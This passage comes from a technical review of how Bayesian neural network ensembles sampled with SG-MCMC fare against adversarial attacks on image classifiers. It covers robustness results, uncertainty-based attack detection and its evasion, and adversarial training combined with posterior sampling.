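### Strong resistance after a million steps

Vadera and colleagues ran SGLD for more than 800 times as many steps, a million on each dataset, with a constant α of 2 × 10⁻⁶ on MNIST and 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ on CIFAR-10. After a burn-in of 1,000 steps on MNIST and 10,000 on CIFAR-10, they kept every hundredth network, or nearly 10,000 per dataset. The baseline was a single network of the same architecture, trained with the Adam optimizer.

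Both FGSM and PGD succeeded much less often against the SGLD ensembles than against the single network, and larger ensembles were harder to attack. Vadera and colleagues plot these results but don't list the values. They explain that the training data barely constrain a single network's decision boundary away from the data, which leaves irregularities an attacker can exploit, and that averaging many equally plausible boundaries gives a smoother one.

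Their success rates are not directly comparable with the robust accuracies in other papers, because they first removed every image that any of the compared models misclassified. All the models therefore started with no errors on the same images, but the remaining images were the easier ones, especially on CIFAR-10, where small networks make many mistakes. Their PGD was also coarse at small budgets. On MNIST each step had size 0.05, which is the entire budget at ε = 0.05, so later steps could not refine the altered image.

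The length of the run probably explains much of the disagreement with Palacci and Hess. Over a million steps, the saved networks had time to move apart, so averaging could remove some of their individual weaknesses. They were still far from independent. Vadera and colleagues used a prior with a standard deviation of about 0.32. On MNIST, a weight constrained only by that prior needs about 100,000 steps for one effective sample, so the whole run gives about ten independent values for that weight. In the earlier linear illustration, averaging over ten independent values reduces the attack's effect on the score only by a factor of about three.

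The rest of the disagreement may come from the quality of the attack.

### The wrong gradient for the ensemble

Vadera and colleagues attacked their ensembles using the average of the members' loss gradients (L_B). They did not use the gradient of the loss on the averaged prediction (L_A), which gives more weight to members that still assign high probability to the correct class.

This error probably has little effect on the FGSM result on MNIST, although FGSM is the weaker attack. FGSM takes its only gradient at the clean image, where most members of a well-trained ensemble are nearly certain of the right class, so the two gradients are close.

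Once PGD has fooled some of the members, averaging the members' loss gradients can misdirect the attack. Suppose ten members classify an image into one of two classes, and partway through the attack six of them give the correct class a probability of 0.9 while the other four give it 0.01. The average probability is 0.544, so the ensemble is still correct. An attack on the loss of the average probability would put 93% of its weight on the logits of the six members that are still correct. The plain average of the loss gradients puts 13% there and the rest on members that the attack has already fooled.

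The error also biases the comparison with the single network in the ensembles' favor. With only one member, the two gradients are identical, so the single network faced the full attack while the ensembles faced a weaker one. The greater resistance of larger ensembles could likewise come from averaging, which may cancel more individual weaknesses, or from more disagreement among members, which makes the attack less accurate.

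The 2020 result is weak evidence of robustness, but none of this shows that the ensembles would fail under a correct attack. If the members' gradients point in similar directions, the choice of weights hardly matters. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the experiment with the correct gradient, so it is unknown how much the incorrect one affected the result.

### Bayesian dark knowledge: distilling the ensemble into one network

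Vadera and colleagues also tested a cheaper substitute for the ensemble. Bayesian dark knowledge, which Balan and colleagues proposed in 2015, trains a single "student" network to reproduce the predictive average. The student learns while SGLD is running, in a repeated cycle:

1. SGLD takes one step, which gives a new setting of the weights θ.
2. The algorithm adds a little Gaussian noise to a batch of training images.
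3. The network with weights θ computes class probabilities p_θ for the noisy images.
4. The student takes one training step to bring its own probabilities q closer to p_θ, as measured by KL(p_θ‖q).

The student never sees the ensemble's average, but it learns it anyway. Writing p̄ for the average of p_θ over the run, the average loss for one image is

$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,q)\big] = -\sum_c \bar p_c \log q_c + \text{constant},$$

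which is smallest when q = p̄. The user can then discard the SGLD networks and make each prediction with one forward pass.

The student was only slightly more robust than a conventionally trained network. Adding more noise in step 2 made it a little more robust but less accurate on clean images. Vadera and colleagues concluded that the student had not learned to match the ensemble's predictions on inputs away from the training data.

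The geometry of the noise supports this explanation. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so if FGSM changes every pixel by 0.1, it moves the image 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 in a single direction. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel moves the image about as far overall, but typically only 0.1 in that direction. Noise strong enough to move it 2.8 in that direction would make the digit unreadable. The student therefore learns what the ensemble predicts in random directions around the training images, and almost nothing about the directions an attacker would choose.

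The unequal attacks may also explain part of the gap. The student is a single network, so FGSM and PGD used its exact gradient. The ensemble may never have had some of the robustness that distillation seemed to lose. Testing the student's adversarial images on the SGLD ensemble would have been a useful check, since the student imitates the ensemble but has an exact gradient.

### SGHMC and interacting chains under FGSM

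Deng and colleagues wanted sparse networks, in which most weights are close to zero. Their method gives each weight in selected layers a prior that mixes two distributions, one that pulls the weight strongly toward zero and one that constrains it less. It samples the weights with SGHMC and adjusts the prior's settings as it samples. They compared this adaptive version with plain SGHMC and with two networks trained by Adam, one with dropout and one without.

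When the attack budget ε was small, the four methods did not differ significantly. As ε grew, the network without dropout lost accuracy fastest, followed by the dropout network, and the two samplers lost it most slowly. At ε = 0.5 on MNIST, both Adam networks did no better than guessing. The adaptive sampler was about 11 percentage points more accurate than the Adam networks and about one point more accurate than plain SGHMC.

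That lead at ε = 0.5 cannot be real robustness, because an attacker with this budget can turn every image the same grey and hold accuracy to about 10%. The adaptive sampler kept roughly 21% accuracy and plain SGHMC roughly 20%, so FGSM missed adversarial inputs for both, whichever networks supplied the gradient. The samplers may have had a real advantage at intermediate budgets, but accuracy under a single FGSM step isn't enough to distinguish that from a failed attack.

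The samplers were also far from the posterior. Deng and colleagues set the temperature to T = 0.001 on MNIST and 0.0004 on FashionMNIST, which reduces the injected noise to about 3% and 2% of its full size. At these temperatures SGHMC behaves much like SGD with momentum, and the ensemble resembles an average of networks saved during ordinary training. A snapshot ensemble would have been a better baseline than single networks, because a comparison with single networks does not show whether sampling contributed anything beyond the averaging.

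Gallego Alcalá ran several SGLD chains in parallel. Each chain follows a combination of all the chains' gradients, with more weight on nearby chains, and an extra term pushes neighbours apart. This repulsion could plausibly produce more varied networks from the same number of chains. On a mixture of two exponential distributions, it reduced the error in the estimated mean from 0.39 to 0.14. Another version, Adam+NR, adds momentum and a separate scale for each weight, as Adam does.

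The attack used FGSM images computed on one fully connected network and tested them on networks of the same architecture trained with SGLD, SGLD with repulsion, and Adam+NR. At low attack strengths, Adam+NR was clearly more accurate than the version without momentum, but at high strengths their accuracies fell to similar levels. This is a transfer test because the attacker never used the sampled networks' gradients. It compares the samplers with one another but does not measure how they would fare in a white-box attack.

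### The missing test with a stronger attack

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested an SG-MCMC ensemble by running PGD or AutoAttack against its averaged prediction. The nearest recent work is *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), which reports FGSM and ten-step PGD tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Its models include a Bayesian network, LB-BNN, but the paper does not describe it as trained with SG-MCMC.

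The same work explains how another of its models, RS-NN, behaves under FGSM by noting that the model is very confident and its loss gradient is zero on correct predictions. Surviving FGSM for that reason is a sign of gradient masking rather than robustness, so the old problem of telling the two apart persists.

### Adversarial images made on cSGLD samples

There is stronger evidence on the related question of whether SG-MCMC helps the attacker. In *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks*, Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2020) used cSGLD samples as the substitute for a target whose weights the attacker lacks. They reasoned that the attacker is uncertain about the target's weights in the same way a Bayesian is uncertain about weights given the data, so a good attack should fool the predictive average over the posterior.

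The attacker knew the target's architecture and training data but could not query it. The attack repeated FGSM for 50 small steps, using the gradient of one sampled network at each step and moving to the next network after each step. Attacking many sampled networks therefore took no more computation than attacking one. Each target was a single network trained in the ordinary way. The table gives the share of correctly classified images that the target misclassified after the attack, at ε = 4/255. The CIFAR-10 networks had 110 layers, and the ImageNet networks were ResNet-50s.

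| Substitute | CIFAR-10, success | CIFAR-10, training epochs | ImageNet, success | ImageNet, training epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 77.6% | 300 | 57.8% | 130 |
| Deep ensemble of 2 | 84.8% | 600 | 74.3% | 260 |
| One cSGLD run | 92.7% | 300 | 90.8% | 225 |
| Deep ensemble of 5 | 94.8% | 1,500 | 92.8% | 650 |
| Deep ensemble of 15 | 97.8% | 4,500 | 98.3% | 1,950 |

The cSGLD run supplied 30 networks on CIFAR-10 and 15 on ImageNet. Gubri and colleagues estimated by interpolation that a deep ensemble would need 3.8 networks on CIFAR-10 and 4.3 on ImageNet to match it. Training those ensembles would take 3.8 times as much computation as cSGLD on CIFAR-10 and 2.5 times as much on ImageNet (5.92 × 10¹⁸ operations instead of 2.36 × 10¹⁸). When more computation is available for training, a deep ensemble is still the better substitute.

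Moving to a new cycle of a cSGLD run and taking more samples within a cycle both raised the attack success rate. On CIFAR-10, moving from the first cycle to the second raised it from 76.6% to 81.6%, and the remaining samples from the second cycle raised it to 87.2%. On ImageNet, most of the improvement came from visiting new modes.

The attack also worked when the attacker did not know the architecture. In one test, Gubri and colleagues combined cSGLD runs on four architectures and attacked a fifth. On ImageNet, this succeeded 79% to 96% of the time, depending on which of the five architectures was the target, compared with 50% to 82% for one ordinary network per architecture. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded 45% to 97% of the time, and four ordinary networks per architecture, which took four times as much training, did better on every target.

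The attacks behind these figures all limited the change per pixel. When Gubri and colleagues instead limited the total length of the change, cSGLD's advantage was often much larger. On CIFAR-10 it reached 92.4%, compared with 62.1% for a deep ensemble of 15 networks. Vanishing gradients explain part of this gap. The gradient was shorter than 10⁻⁸ on 59% of the CIFAR-10 test images for an ordinary network, compared with 3% for a cSGLD network. Vanishing gradients have less effect on an attack that uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so the per-pixel results are a better guide to how well adversarial images transfer.

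On MNIST, gradients vanished on 78% to 92% of images for ordinary networks, depending on the architecture, and on 5% to 31% for cSGLD networks. A white-box comparison that doesn't account for this could make ordinary training look more robust than it is relative to cSGLD. For HMC, about 86% of the gradients had vanished in the individual networks, and averaging across networks didn't change that share. This fits numerical saturation better than gradients cancelling across the posterior.

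### Keeping the samples secret or redrawing them

Vadera and colleagues called their attack very strong because it assumed access to every network in the ensemble, although the defender could replace the networks at any time. The transfer results suggest that keeping the samples secret, or continually drawing new ones, would be a weak defence. The targets in the table had secret weights, yet the attacker fooled them more than 90% of the time without querying them. A defender's SG-MCMC networks would be secret in the same sense, and an attacker with the training data could run the same sampler.

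Averaging over networks further limits the benefit of keeping them secret. Here, each of the 700 weights in the linear illustration has a shared component of size 0.02 plus a component that varies between networks. The table gives the expected shift in the ensemble's score when the attacker has the exact networks and when they draw independent networks from the same distribution.

| Networks in the ensemble | Exact copy of the ensemble | 10 networks of the attacker's own | 100 networks of the attacker's own |
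|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 | 0.66 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 0.66 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 1.4 | 0.66 | 1.3 |

Keeping the weights secret hides only the components of the weakness that vary between networks. These make up most of a single network's weakness, so an attack on it is much less effective without the weights. Averaging 100 networks cancels most of these components and leaves the shared component, which an attacker can estimate from any large set of samples. If the clean score is 1, an attacker can change the label using 100 networks of their own. In a real network, the outcome would depend on the size of the shared component.

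Redrawing the samples is also difficult in practice. If the defender lets the chain continue, the new networks closely resemble the old ones. In the MNIST runs of Vadera and colleagues, a weight constrained only by the prior would need about 100,000 further steps, a tenth of the original run, to take an effectively independent value. Starting new chains from scratch would give networks less like the old ones, but the defender would have to repeat the burn-in each time.

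Gubri and colleagues did not test this defence directly, because none of their targets was a sampled ensemble. An averaged prediction might resist transferred images better than a single network, since an image has to fool enough members at once. It might also be easier to fool, because the attack already targets the predictive average. A direct test would train two ensembles with independent runs of the same sampler, compute adversarial images on one and try them on the other. The gap between that success rate and the white-box success rate would measure how much protection secrecy provides.

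## Can disagreement among samples expose an attack?

In published tests, rejecting uncertain inputs stops many attacks when the attacker has access to only a single network, but it mostly fails when the attacker can use the whole predictive distribution.

### Accuracy after rejection

For each input, the system computes an uncertainty score, such as the entropy of the predictive average, and answers only if the score is below a threshold. *Selective accuracy* is the accuracy on the inputs it accepts. No single threshold suits every use, so Feng and colleagues average selective accuracy over rejection rates from 0% to 99%, in steps of one percentage point.

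Half of Feng and colleagues' test images are clean and half are attacked. Suppose the ensemble labels every clean image correctly and every attacked image wrongly. Accuracy then starts at 50%. A perfect detector rejects the attacked images first, so accuracy on the remaining images reaches 100% once half have been rejected. Random rejection leaves accuracy at 50%. The worst detector rejects the clean images first, and accuracy falls to zero. Feng and colleagues report average accuracies of 87.5%, 50% and 12.5% for these three cases.

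The highest and lowest figures are slightly too extreme because they assume that accuracy changes in a straight line. When a perfect detector has rejected 25 of 100 images, 50 of the remaining 75 are correct, which is 67% and not 75%. The exact limits are

$$\frac{1+\ln 2}{2} \approx 84.7\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1-\ln 2}{2} \approx 15.3\%.$$

A score above 50% does not always mean that the attack was detected. If the attack fails on some images, even random rejection scores above 50%. Function-space VI, for example, still classified 42% of MNIST images correctly after FGSM, so random rejection would score about 71%.

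### SGLD samples against an attacker who holds one of them

Wang, Vicol and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Distillation of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, provide the main direct evidence on SG-MCMC. They sampled a small MNIST network, with one hidden layer of 100 units, using SGLD. The attacker knew the architecture and one sampled network, and used that network to alter 6,000 images. The defender then measured how much 1,000 sampled networks disagreed about each image:

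$$U(x) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p_s\cdot p_s \;-\; \bar p\cdot\bar p$$

This is the variance of the class probabilities across networks, summed over the classes. It worked better than entropy or mutual information in this test.

Wang and colleagues compared SGLD with Monte Carlo dropout and with a generator, a network they trained to produce new weight settings resembling the SGLD samples. With the generator, the user doesn't need to store the samples. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that an attacked image has a higher score than a clean one.

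| Source of the attack | Attack | SGLD | Dropout | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One SGLD network | FGSM | 0.838 | 0.550 | 0.759 |
| One SGLD network | PGD | 0.850 | 0.569 | 0.828 |
| One dropout network | FGSM | 0.940 | 0.895 | 0.917 |
| One dropout network | PGD | 0.940 | 0.884 | 0.916 |

SGLD was the best detector in all four rows. Dropout did little better than chance on attacks from an SGLD network. SGLD scored lower on those attacks than on attacks from a dropout network, so detection was harder when the attacker's network came from the defender's distribution.

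An area of 0.84 is modest for a security measure. If the scores of clean and attacked images followed Gaussians with equal spread, a threshold that rejected 5% of clean images would catch only about 40% of attacked ones. The test also counts flagging an attacked image as a success even if the ensemble would have labelled it correctly.

*SDE-Net* (2020) adds a second comparison, with preconditioned SGLD. Under FGSM, this sampler and the paper's own method detected attacks about equally well, and both did better than the other methods. On MNIST, every method approached a perfect score when the perturbation was large. The paper also tested PGD and concluded that detecting such strong attacks on high-dimensional images needs further work.

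### Why one network is not enough for a fair test

An attack on one network tends to create the disagreement that the detector measures. Suppose ten networks choose between two classes, each giving the correct class a probability of 0.9, and an attack lowers that probability to 0.1 in any network it fools.

| Networks fooled | Average probability of the correct class | Disagreement U |
|---|---|---|
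| 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.115 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.320 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0 |

An attacker with one network may fool only that network, which raises U without changing the label, but an attacker with all ten can try to fool them all, and U stays at zero if that works. PGD gains little over FGSM when it attacks one network, because the extra steps exploit weaknesses specific to that network. This may explain why Wang and colleagues found PGD no harder to detect than FGSM. They called their test gray-box and asked for tests on CIFAR-10 with attacks designed around the detector.

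*Bayesian Hypernetworks* (2017) cites experiments from two earlier papers in which model uncertainty, like U in the table, rose and then fell as the perturbation grew. An image is ambiguous near the boundary between two classes but not far inside the wrong class, so a weak attack that stops near the boundary is easier to detect than a strong one. The networks in *Bayesian Hypernetworks*, which learn to generate distributions over weights, grew steadily more uncertain under FGSM, but the attack took its gradient from only one sample.

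Attackers can evade a detector that relies on disagreement among dropout predictions, as Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023) recount in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*. Feinman and colleagues used the variance of these predictions to detect 96% of adversarial images on CIFAR-10, with 1% false alarms. Carlini and Wagner then designed an attack that both changed the label and lowered the variance. It bypassed the detector 98% of the time, although it needed notably large perturbations.

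In *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, Smith and Gal (2018) argued that mutual information was an effective detector and proposed ensembles of probabilistic models to overcome the weaknesses of dropout. Besides the batch-normalization error, their code clipped noisy images to the range from 0 to 1, even though pixel values went up to 255. This erased most of the differences between the noisy images, so the network was misleadingly certain about them. When Feng and colleagues fixed the errors, rejecting uncertain images no longer raised accuracy, and mutual information did no better than total entropy.

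Feng and colleagues also cite Tramèr's 2022 result that a good detector can be converted into a robust classifier, though the conversion takes an impractical amount of computation. Claims of reliable detection therefore deserve as much suspicion as claims of robust classification.

### Changing the label, then lowering the uncertainty

Feng and colleagues' attack, PGD+, has two stages. The first takes 40 PGD steps to increase the loss of the averaged prediction. It uses the network's original prediction as the label, so the attacker does not need the true one. The second stage starts from the resulting image and takes 40 more steps to reduce total entropy. Both stages stay within ε of the original image.

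The order matters because reducing entropy on a correctly classified image would usually make the correct prediction more confident. Once the first stage has caused a misclassification, reducing entropy tends to strengthen the wrong prediction. Feng and colleagues found that attacking in this order was more effective than 80 steps of attacking accuracy alone, or a single objective that combined accuracy and uncertainty.

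The table gives average selective accuracy at the same budgets as in their robust-accuracy tests.

| Dataset and method | FGSM | PGD | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 86.7% | 63.2% | 60.2% |
| MNIST, VI with independent Gaussians | 75.0% | 35.3% | 20.3% |
| MNIST, function-space VI | 88.5% | 38.8% | 17.5% |
| MNIST, Monte Carlo dropout | 83.3% | 24.6% | 27.3% |
| FashionMNIST, HMC | 76.2% | 47.7% | 41.3% |
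| FashionMNIST, VI with independent Gaussians | 62.0% | 30.7% | 24.9% |
| FashionMNIST, function-space VI | 69.6% | 30.9% | 24.2% |
| FashionMNIST, Monte Carlo dropout | 75.3% | 31.9% | 28.9% |
| CIFAR-10, VI with independent Gaussians | 82.4% | 19.8% | 19.9% |
| CIFAR-10, function-space VI | 85.2% | 20.8% | 20.1% |
| CIFAR-10, Monte Carlo dropout | 77.0% | 22.9% | 19.7% |

Detection worked against FGSM but mostly failed against PGD. Ordinary PGD does not target uncertainty, yet it made most methods more certain about attacked images than about clean ones. A user who rejected the most uncertain images would then have discarded mainly correct predictions. The second stage of PGD+ often made this effect worse, but most of it was already present after the first stage.

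On MNIST, HMC scored 60.2%, above the 50% expected from random rejection, although Feng and colleagues write that every method failed and came close to the minimum. PGD had reduced HMC's robust accuracy to below 1%, so its score of 63.2% under that attack must come from detection. On FashionMNIST, HMC scored below random rejection but still did better than the other methods.

Feng and colleagues expected HMC to do better because it approximates the posterior more accurately. Their experiments don't show that this accuracy was the cause. They describe training HMC on 10,000 MNIST images to save memory and mention no such limit for the other methods. Having less training data could also have made the HMC networks less confident in wrong labels. The HMC chain was also so short that its 100 networks may have differed very little.

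The attack could also have been stronger. Using all 100 HMC networks at each step, instead of 10, might have lowered the 60.2% further.

### Making unfamiliar inputs look familiar

An attacker may instead want to keep a model from flagging an input that belongs to none of its training classes. Feng and colleagues tested this by mixing clean, familiar images with an equal number of unfamiliar ones. FashionMNIST served as the unfamiliar data for MNIST, MNIST for FashionMNIST, and SVHN for CIFAR-10. The researchers altered only the unfamiliar images, using PGD to reduce total uncertainty. The attack did not need to change the predicted labels, since no label could be correct for those images.

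Without an attack, all four methods scored about 84% on MNIST, close to the maximum of 84.7%. PGD reduced HMC's score to 47.2%, compared with 20.0% for dropout, 18.0% for VI with independent Gaussians and 15.5% for function-space VI. HMC's score is slightly below the level of random rejection, but its reported spread of 2.1 points makes the difference hard to distinguish from chance. HMC had a similar advantage on FashionMNIST, scoring 45.1% compared with 15.2% to 21.4% for the others.

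On CIFAR-10, the three methods other than HMC scored between 15.2% and 15.3%, the worst possible result, because the detector rejected nearly every familiar image before any house number. FGSM did much less damage on CIFAR-10, where scores were 73% to 78%. On FashionMNIST, however, even this one-step attack reduced function-space VI to 28.9%.

The evidence for SG-MCMC covers only the easier case, detecting unfamiliar inputs that have not been attacked to make them look familiar. In another MNIST test, Wang and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of notMNIST letters by five, and SGLD separated these letters from digits with an area under the ROC curve of 0.981.

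### Choosing the whole predictive distribution

PGD+ pushes uncertainty down as far as it can. Arce and colleagues let the attacker choose a particular result. One version of their attack moves an average under the predictive distribution toward a target G*. If g is the quantity to average and μ(x′) its average for the altered input x′, the attack minimizes ‖μ(x′) − G*‖². Its gradient is

$$2\big(\mu(x')-G^*\big)^{\top}\nabla\mu(x'), \qquad \nabla\mu(x') = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\mid x',\theta}\big[\nabla g + g\,\nabla\log p(y\mid x',\theta)\big].$$

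The attacker draws networks from the posterior, draws a label or value y from each, and averages the terms. The ∇log p term accounts for how changing the input changes the probability of each y. The full gradient multiplies two averages, so the attacker estimates them from separate samples. If the samples were shared, the errors in the two estimates would be correlated and bias their product.

To raise a classifier's entropy, the attacker defines g as a vector with 1 for the drawn class and 0 for every other class. The average of g is then the ensemble's class probabilities. With ten classes, the target G* gives each class a probability of 0.1.

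The other version chooses a complete target distribution π_A, and minimizes its KL divergence from the ensemble's prediction. This gradient is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_A}\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}[\nabla p(y\mid x',\theta)]}{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}[p(y\mid x',\theta)]}\right].$$

Replacing the numerator and denominator with sample averages gives a biased estimate, because the ratio of two noisy averages does not on average equal the true ratio. The bias shrinks as the number of samples grows. Arce and colleagues remove it by writing the exact gradient as a rough estimate plus an infinite series of corrections, each using twice as many samples as the one before. At each step, the attack computes a few randomly chosen terms and divides each by its probability of being chosen. Corrections that need many samples are chosen rarely enough to keep the average amount of computation finite.

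An attack on a saved SG-MCMC ensemble requires neither device, because the ensemble's posterior averages are sums over a fixed list of networks, which the attacker can compute exactly. If π_A assigns probability 1 to one wrong class, the gradient reduces to that of −log p̄ for that class. This is a targeted attack on the ensemble's averaged prediction, and if it succeeds, the ensemble predicts the wrong label with low entropy.

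Arce and colleagues limited the total length of the attack's change, not the change per input. In their regression tests, they attacked Bayesian linear models, trying to move the predicted mean to twice the training average. On a California housing dataset, a change of length 0.2 reduced the typical distance to that target from 2.27 to 0.36. On a building-energy dataset, even a change of length 0.5 reduced it only from 5.96 to 3.52.

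Their closest test to SG-MCMC used a small neural network for wine quality. It had three hidden units and was sampled with NUTS, a version of HMC that sets its own trajectory length. The attack's target was a distribution with twice the original mean and four times the variance. A change of length 0.7 raised the predicted probability of a quality score above 7.5 from almost zero to more than 0.9. A good posterior sampler did not prevent the manipulation, although results from a network this small are weak evidence about image classifiers.

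For classification, they used VI to train an MNIST network with two hidden layers of ten units. Changes of length 0.5 greatly raised the entropy of digits. Lowering the entropy of notMNIST letters was harder, but changes of the same length nearly removed the difference between letters and digits. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of this length spread evenly over 784 pixels moves each by only 0.018. The MNIST budget of 0.3 per pixel allows changes of length up to 8.4.

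Uncertainty is harder to manipulate when it comes mainly from noise in the data. Arce and colleagues' linear model had little uncertainty about its weights when the dataset had 1,000 points, about 700 of them for training, and the two inputs were independent. Its noise level was also the same everywhere, so an attacker could do little to increase the predictive variance. With only ten points, the attack worked by moving inputs away from the data, where weight uncertainty had a larger effect. It also worked with 1,000 points when the inputs had a correlation of about 0.98, because the data then left some combinations of weights poorly constrained.

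### Attacks that leave the label alone

Ledda and colleagues consider an attacker who wants to distort the uncertainty estimate, whether or not the prediction is right. Raising the estimate could make a doctor recheck scans that the system had read correctly, and lowering it could hide scans that need checking. Their experiments cover only attacks that lower it.

Three attack objectives were compared. One minimizes the variance of the networks' predictions. Another pushes the average prediction toward the most likely wrong class, as in Carlini and Wagner's attack. The third, the *stabilizing attack*, pushes the average toward whichever class is already most likely. This avoids crossing a class boundary, where the networks would temporarily disagree more. The stabilizing attack increases confidence in the existing prediction, whether or not it is correct, and so conceals the mistake when an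 image is misclassified.

The tests used CIFAR-10, 150 steps of PGD and perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. The stabilizing attack reduced both variance and entropy more than directly minimizing the variance did. Neither attack lowered classification accuracy, so an evaluator who measured only robust accuracy would have missed them.

At 8/255, the variance of a deep ensemble of five networks fell to around 10⁻⁶, compared with around 10⁻⁴ for networks trained with dropout. Ledda and colleagues were surprised to find the deep ensemble least robust, and suggest that adding members might help. Dropout's randomness probably explains part of the gap, because it draws new networks for each prediction, whereas the attacker can optimize against the exact five networks in the ensemble.

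The attacks also made unfamiliar images harder to detect in a mixture of 600 CIFAR-10 and 900 CIFAR-100 images. As the attack budget for the CIFAR-100 images grew, rejection became less useful, and eventually the detectors rejected the familiar CIFAR-10 images first.

### How far these results apply to SG-MCMC

Wang and colleagues tested SG-MCMC directly, as did *SDE-Net*. The results for PGD+, attacks on the predictive distribution and the stabilizing attack come from tests on HMC, VI, dropout, deep ensembles and Bayesian linear models. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) tests with PGD+ and an entropy-raising attack, but its Bayesian networks also use VI.

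The attacks need only the gradient of the averaged prediction or of its uncertainty, and a white-box attacker can compute both from a saved SG-MCMC ensemble. It would be surprising if SG-MCMC detection survived attacks that defeated all the other methods on CIFAR-10.

How badly it would fail is less clear. A sampled ensemble may contain hundreds of networks instead of five, and an attack has to make them agree on one wrong class. HMC's remaining advantage on MNIST could carry over to a sampler that approximates the posterior well. But while Wang and colleagues' SGLD update adds noise at full strength (T = 1), many image classifiers use much colder posteriors, whose networks disagree less even before an attack.

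Testing this in Wang and colleagues' experimental setup would take little compute. Running all 80 steps of PGD+ against their 1,000 networks takes 80,000 forward and backward passes per image. With about 80,000 weights per network, that is roughly 25 billion arithmetic operations, which a modern graphics card can do in about a second. The second stage should minimize U, the score their detector used, because an attack on entropy alone might leave some disagreement in place.

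## Combining posterior sampling with adversarial training

Every SG-MCMC ensemble attacked so far was trained only on clean images. *Adversarial training*, the most prominent way to make a network more robust before deployment, includes attacked images in training. Several groups have combined it with Bayesian methods, usually VI. Their networks withstood attacks better than undefended ones, but most of the experiments do not show whether the posterior helped.

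### Training on the worst perturbation

Early adversarial training generated adversarial images and added them to the training set. Mądry and colleagues moved the search inside the training loop, which Liu and colleagues write as minimizing the largest loss within the budget:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)$$

At each training step, PGD searches for the perturbations δ_i that most increase the current network's loss, and the optimizer then lowers the loss on the perturbed images. For a small perturbation budget ε, the largest loss is roughly L + ε‖∇ₓL‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. Adversarial training therefore penalizes the large input gradients that FGSM and PGD exploit. Liu and colleagues note that on CIFAR-10 the loss can stay steep around test images even after training has flattened it around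 the training images. They added random weights for this reason.

### What the sampler targets

Since the loss is −log p(y|x, θ), the same change to the potential energy gives

$$U_{\text{adv}}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big[-\log p(y_i\mid x_i+\delta_i,\theta)\big] - \log p(\theta).$$

An SGLD step on this target draws a batch, attacks each image using the current weights, and computes the scaled gradient on the attacked images. It then updates the weights and adds noise as usual. The gradient can treat δ_i as fixed because, at the worst perturbation, no small change that the budget allows raises the loss to first order. But PGD finds the worst perturbation only approximately, and a smaller step size does not remove the resulting error.

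The target is also not strictly a posterior, because the likelihoods under attack don't sum to 1 over the labels. Suppose a network gives two classes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the worst perturbation lowers the probability of the correct class by 0.1, whichever class that is. The likelihoods of the two labels under attack are then 0.7 and 0.1, which sum to 0.8. Normalizing exp(−U_adv) still gives a distribution over weights, but its spread no longer describes uncertainty under a probability model of the labels.

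Each sampled network faces its own worst perturbation during training, while an attacker on the ensemble has to choose one perturbation for all of them. If p_s(δ) is the probability that network s gives the correct class,

$$\max_\delta\Big[-\log\frac1S\sum_s p_s(\delta)\Big] \;\le\; \frac1S\sum_s \max_\delta\big[-\log p_s(\delta)\big].$$

The ensemble's worst loss is therefore at most the average of its members' worst losses. A single optimized network could still have a lower worst loss, because a sampler at T = 1 mostly visits weights with a higher loss than those an optimizer finds.

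The earlier linear illustration shows both effects. It had 700 inputs that were always zero in the training data, so their weights kept a Gaussian prior with standard deviation 0.1. If training uses images attacked with ε = 0.1, each of these weights lowers every training score by up to 0.1|w|. If there are 50,000 images and the wrong class gets an average probability of 1% after the attack, this adds a penalty of about 0.1 × 50,000 × 0.01 × |w| = 50|w| per weight to U, on top of the prior's 50w². The table gives the expected shift in the averaged score under attack.

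| Independent samples | Trained on clean images | Trained on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Training on attacked images and averaging the networks both help in this example. The new penalty also shrinks any weakness that all the networks share, which averaging leaves in place. But a single network at the minimum of U_adv would have all 700 weights equal to zero, so these inputs could not shift its output. Sampling therefore improves on one random draw from the posterior in this example, but not on a single network trained to that minimum.

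*Nesterov smoothing for sampling without smoothness* (2022) sampled a related distribution for logistic regression, using the worst case over perturbed versions of a dataset with 1,000 records and 20 features. On perturbed test data, these samples gave more accurate predictions and a higher log-likelihood than samples from the ordinary posterior. Predictions were averaged over samples in both cases, so the gain came from the altered likelihood. *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness* (2021) also changed the likelihood to model perturbations. It counted a test image as robust only if no adversarial example existed within the perturbation budget, which is stricter than requiring that a particular attack fail.

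### Sampling the attacks as well as the weights

*Bayesian Adversarial Learning* (Ye and Zhu, 2018) is the most direct combination of adversarial training with SG-MCMC. Ye and Zhu worried that a network trained against one worst-case perturbation might fail sharply against a stronger attack than its training allowed for. They therefore put a distribution over perturbed datasets D̃ and alternated between two sampling steps:

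$$p(\tilde D\mid\theta,D)\propto \exp\big(L(\tilde D;\theta)-\lambda\,c(\tilde D,D)\big), \qquad p(\theta\mid\tilde D)\propto \exp\big(-L(\tilde D;\theta)\big)\,p(\theta)$$

Here L is the total loss, c measures how far D̃ has moved from the real data D, and λ sets how heavily this movement is penalised. The first distribution gives higher probability to data on which the current network has high loss, and the second gives higher probability to weights that have low loss on those data.

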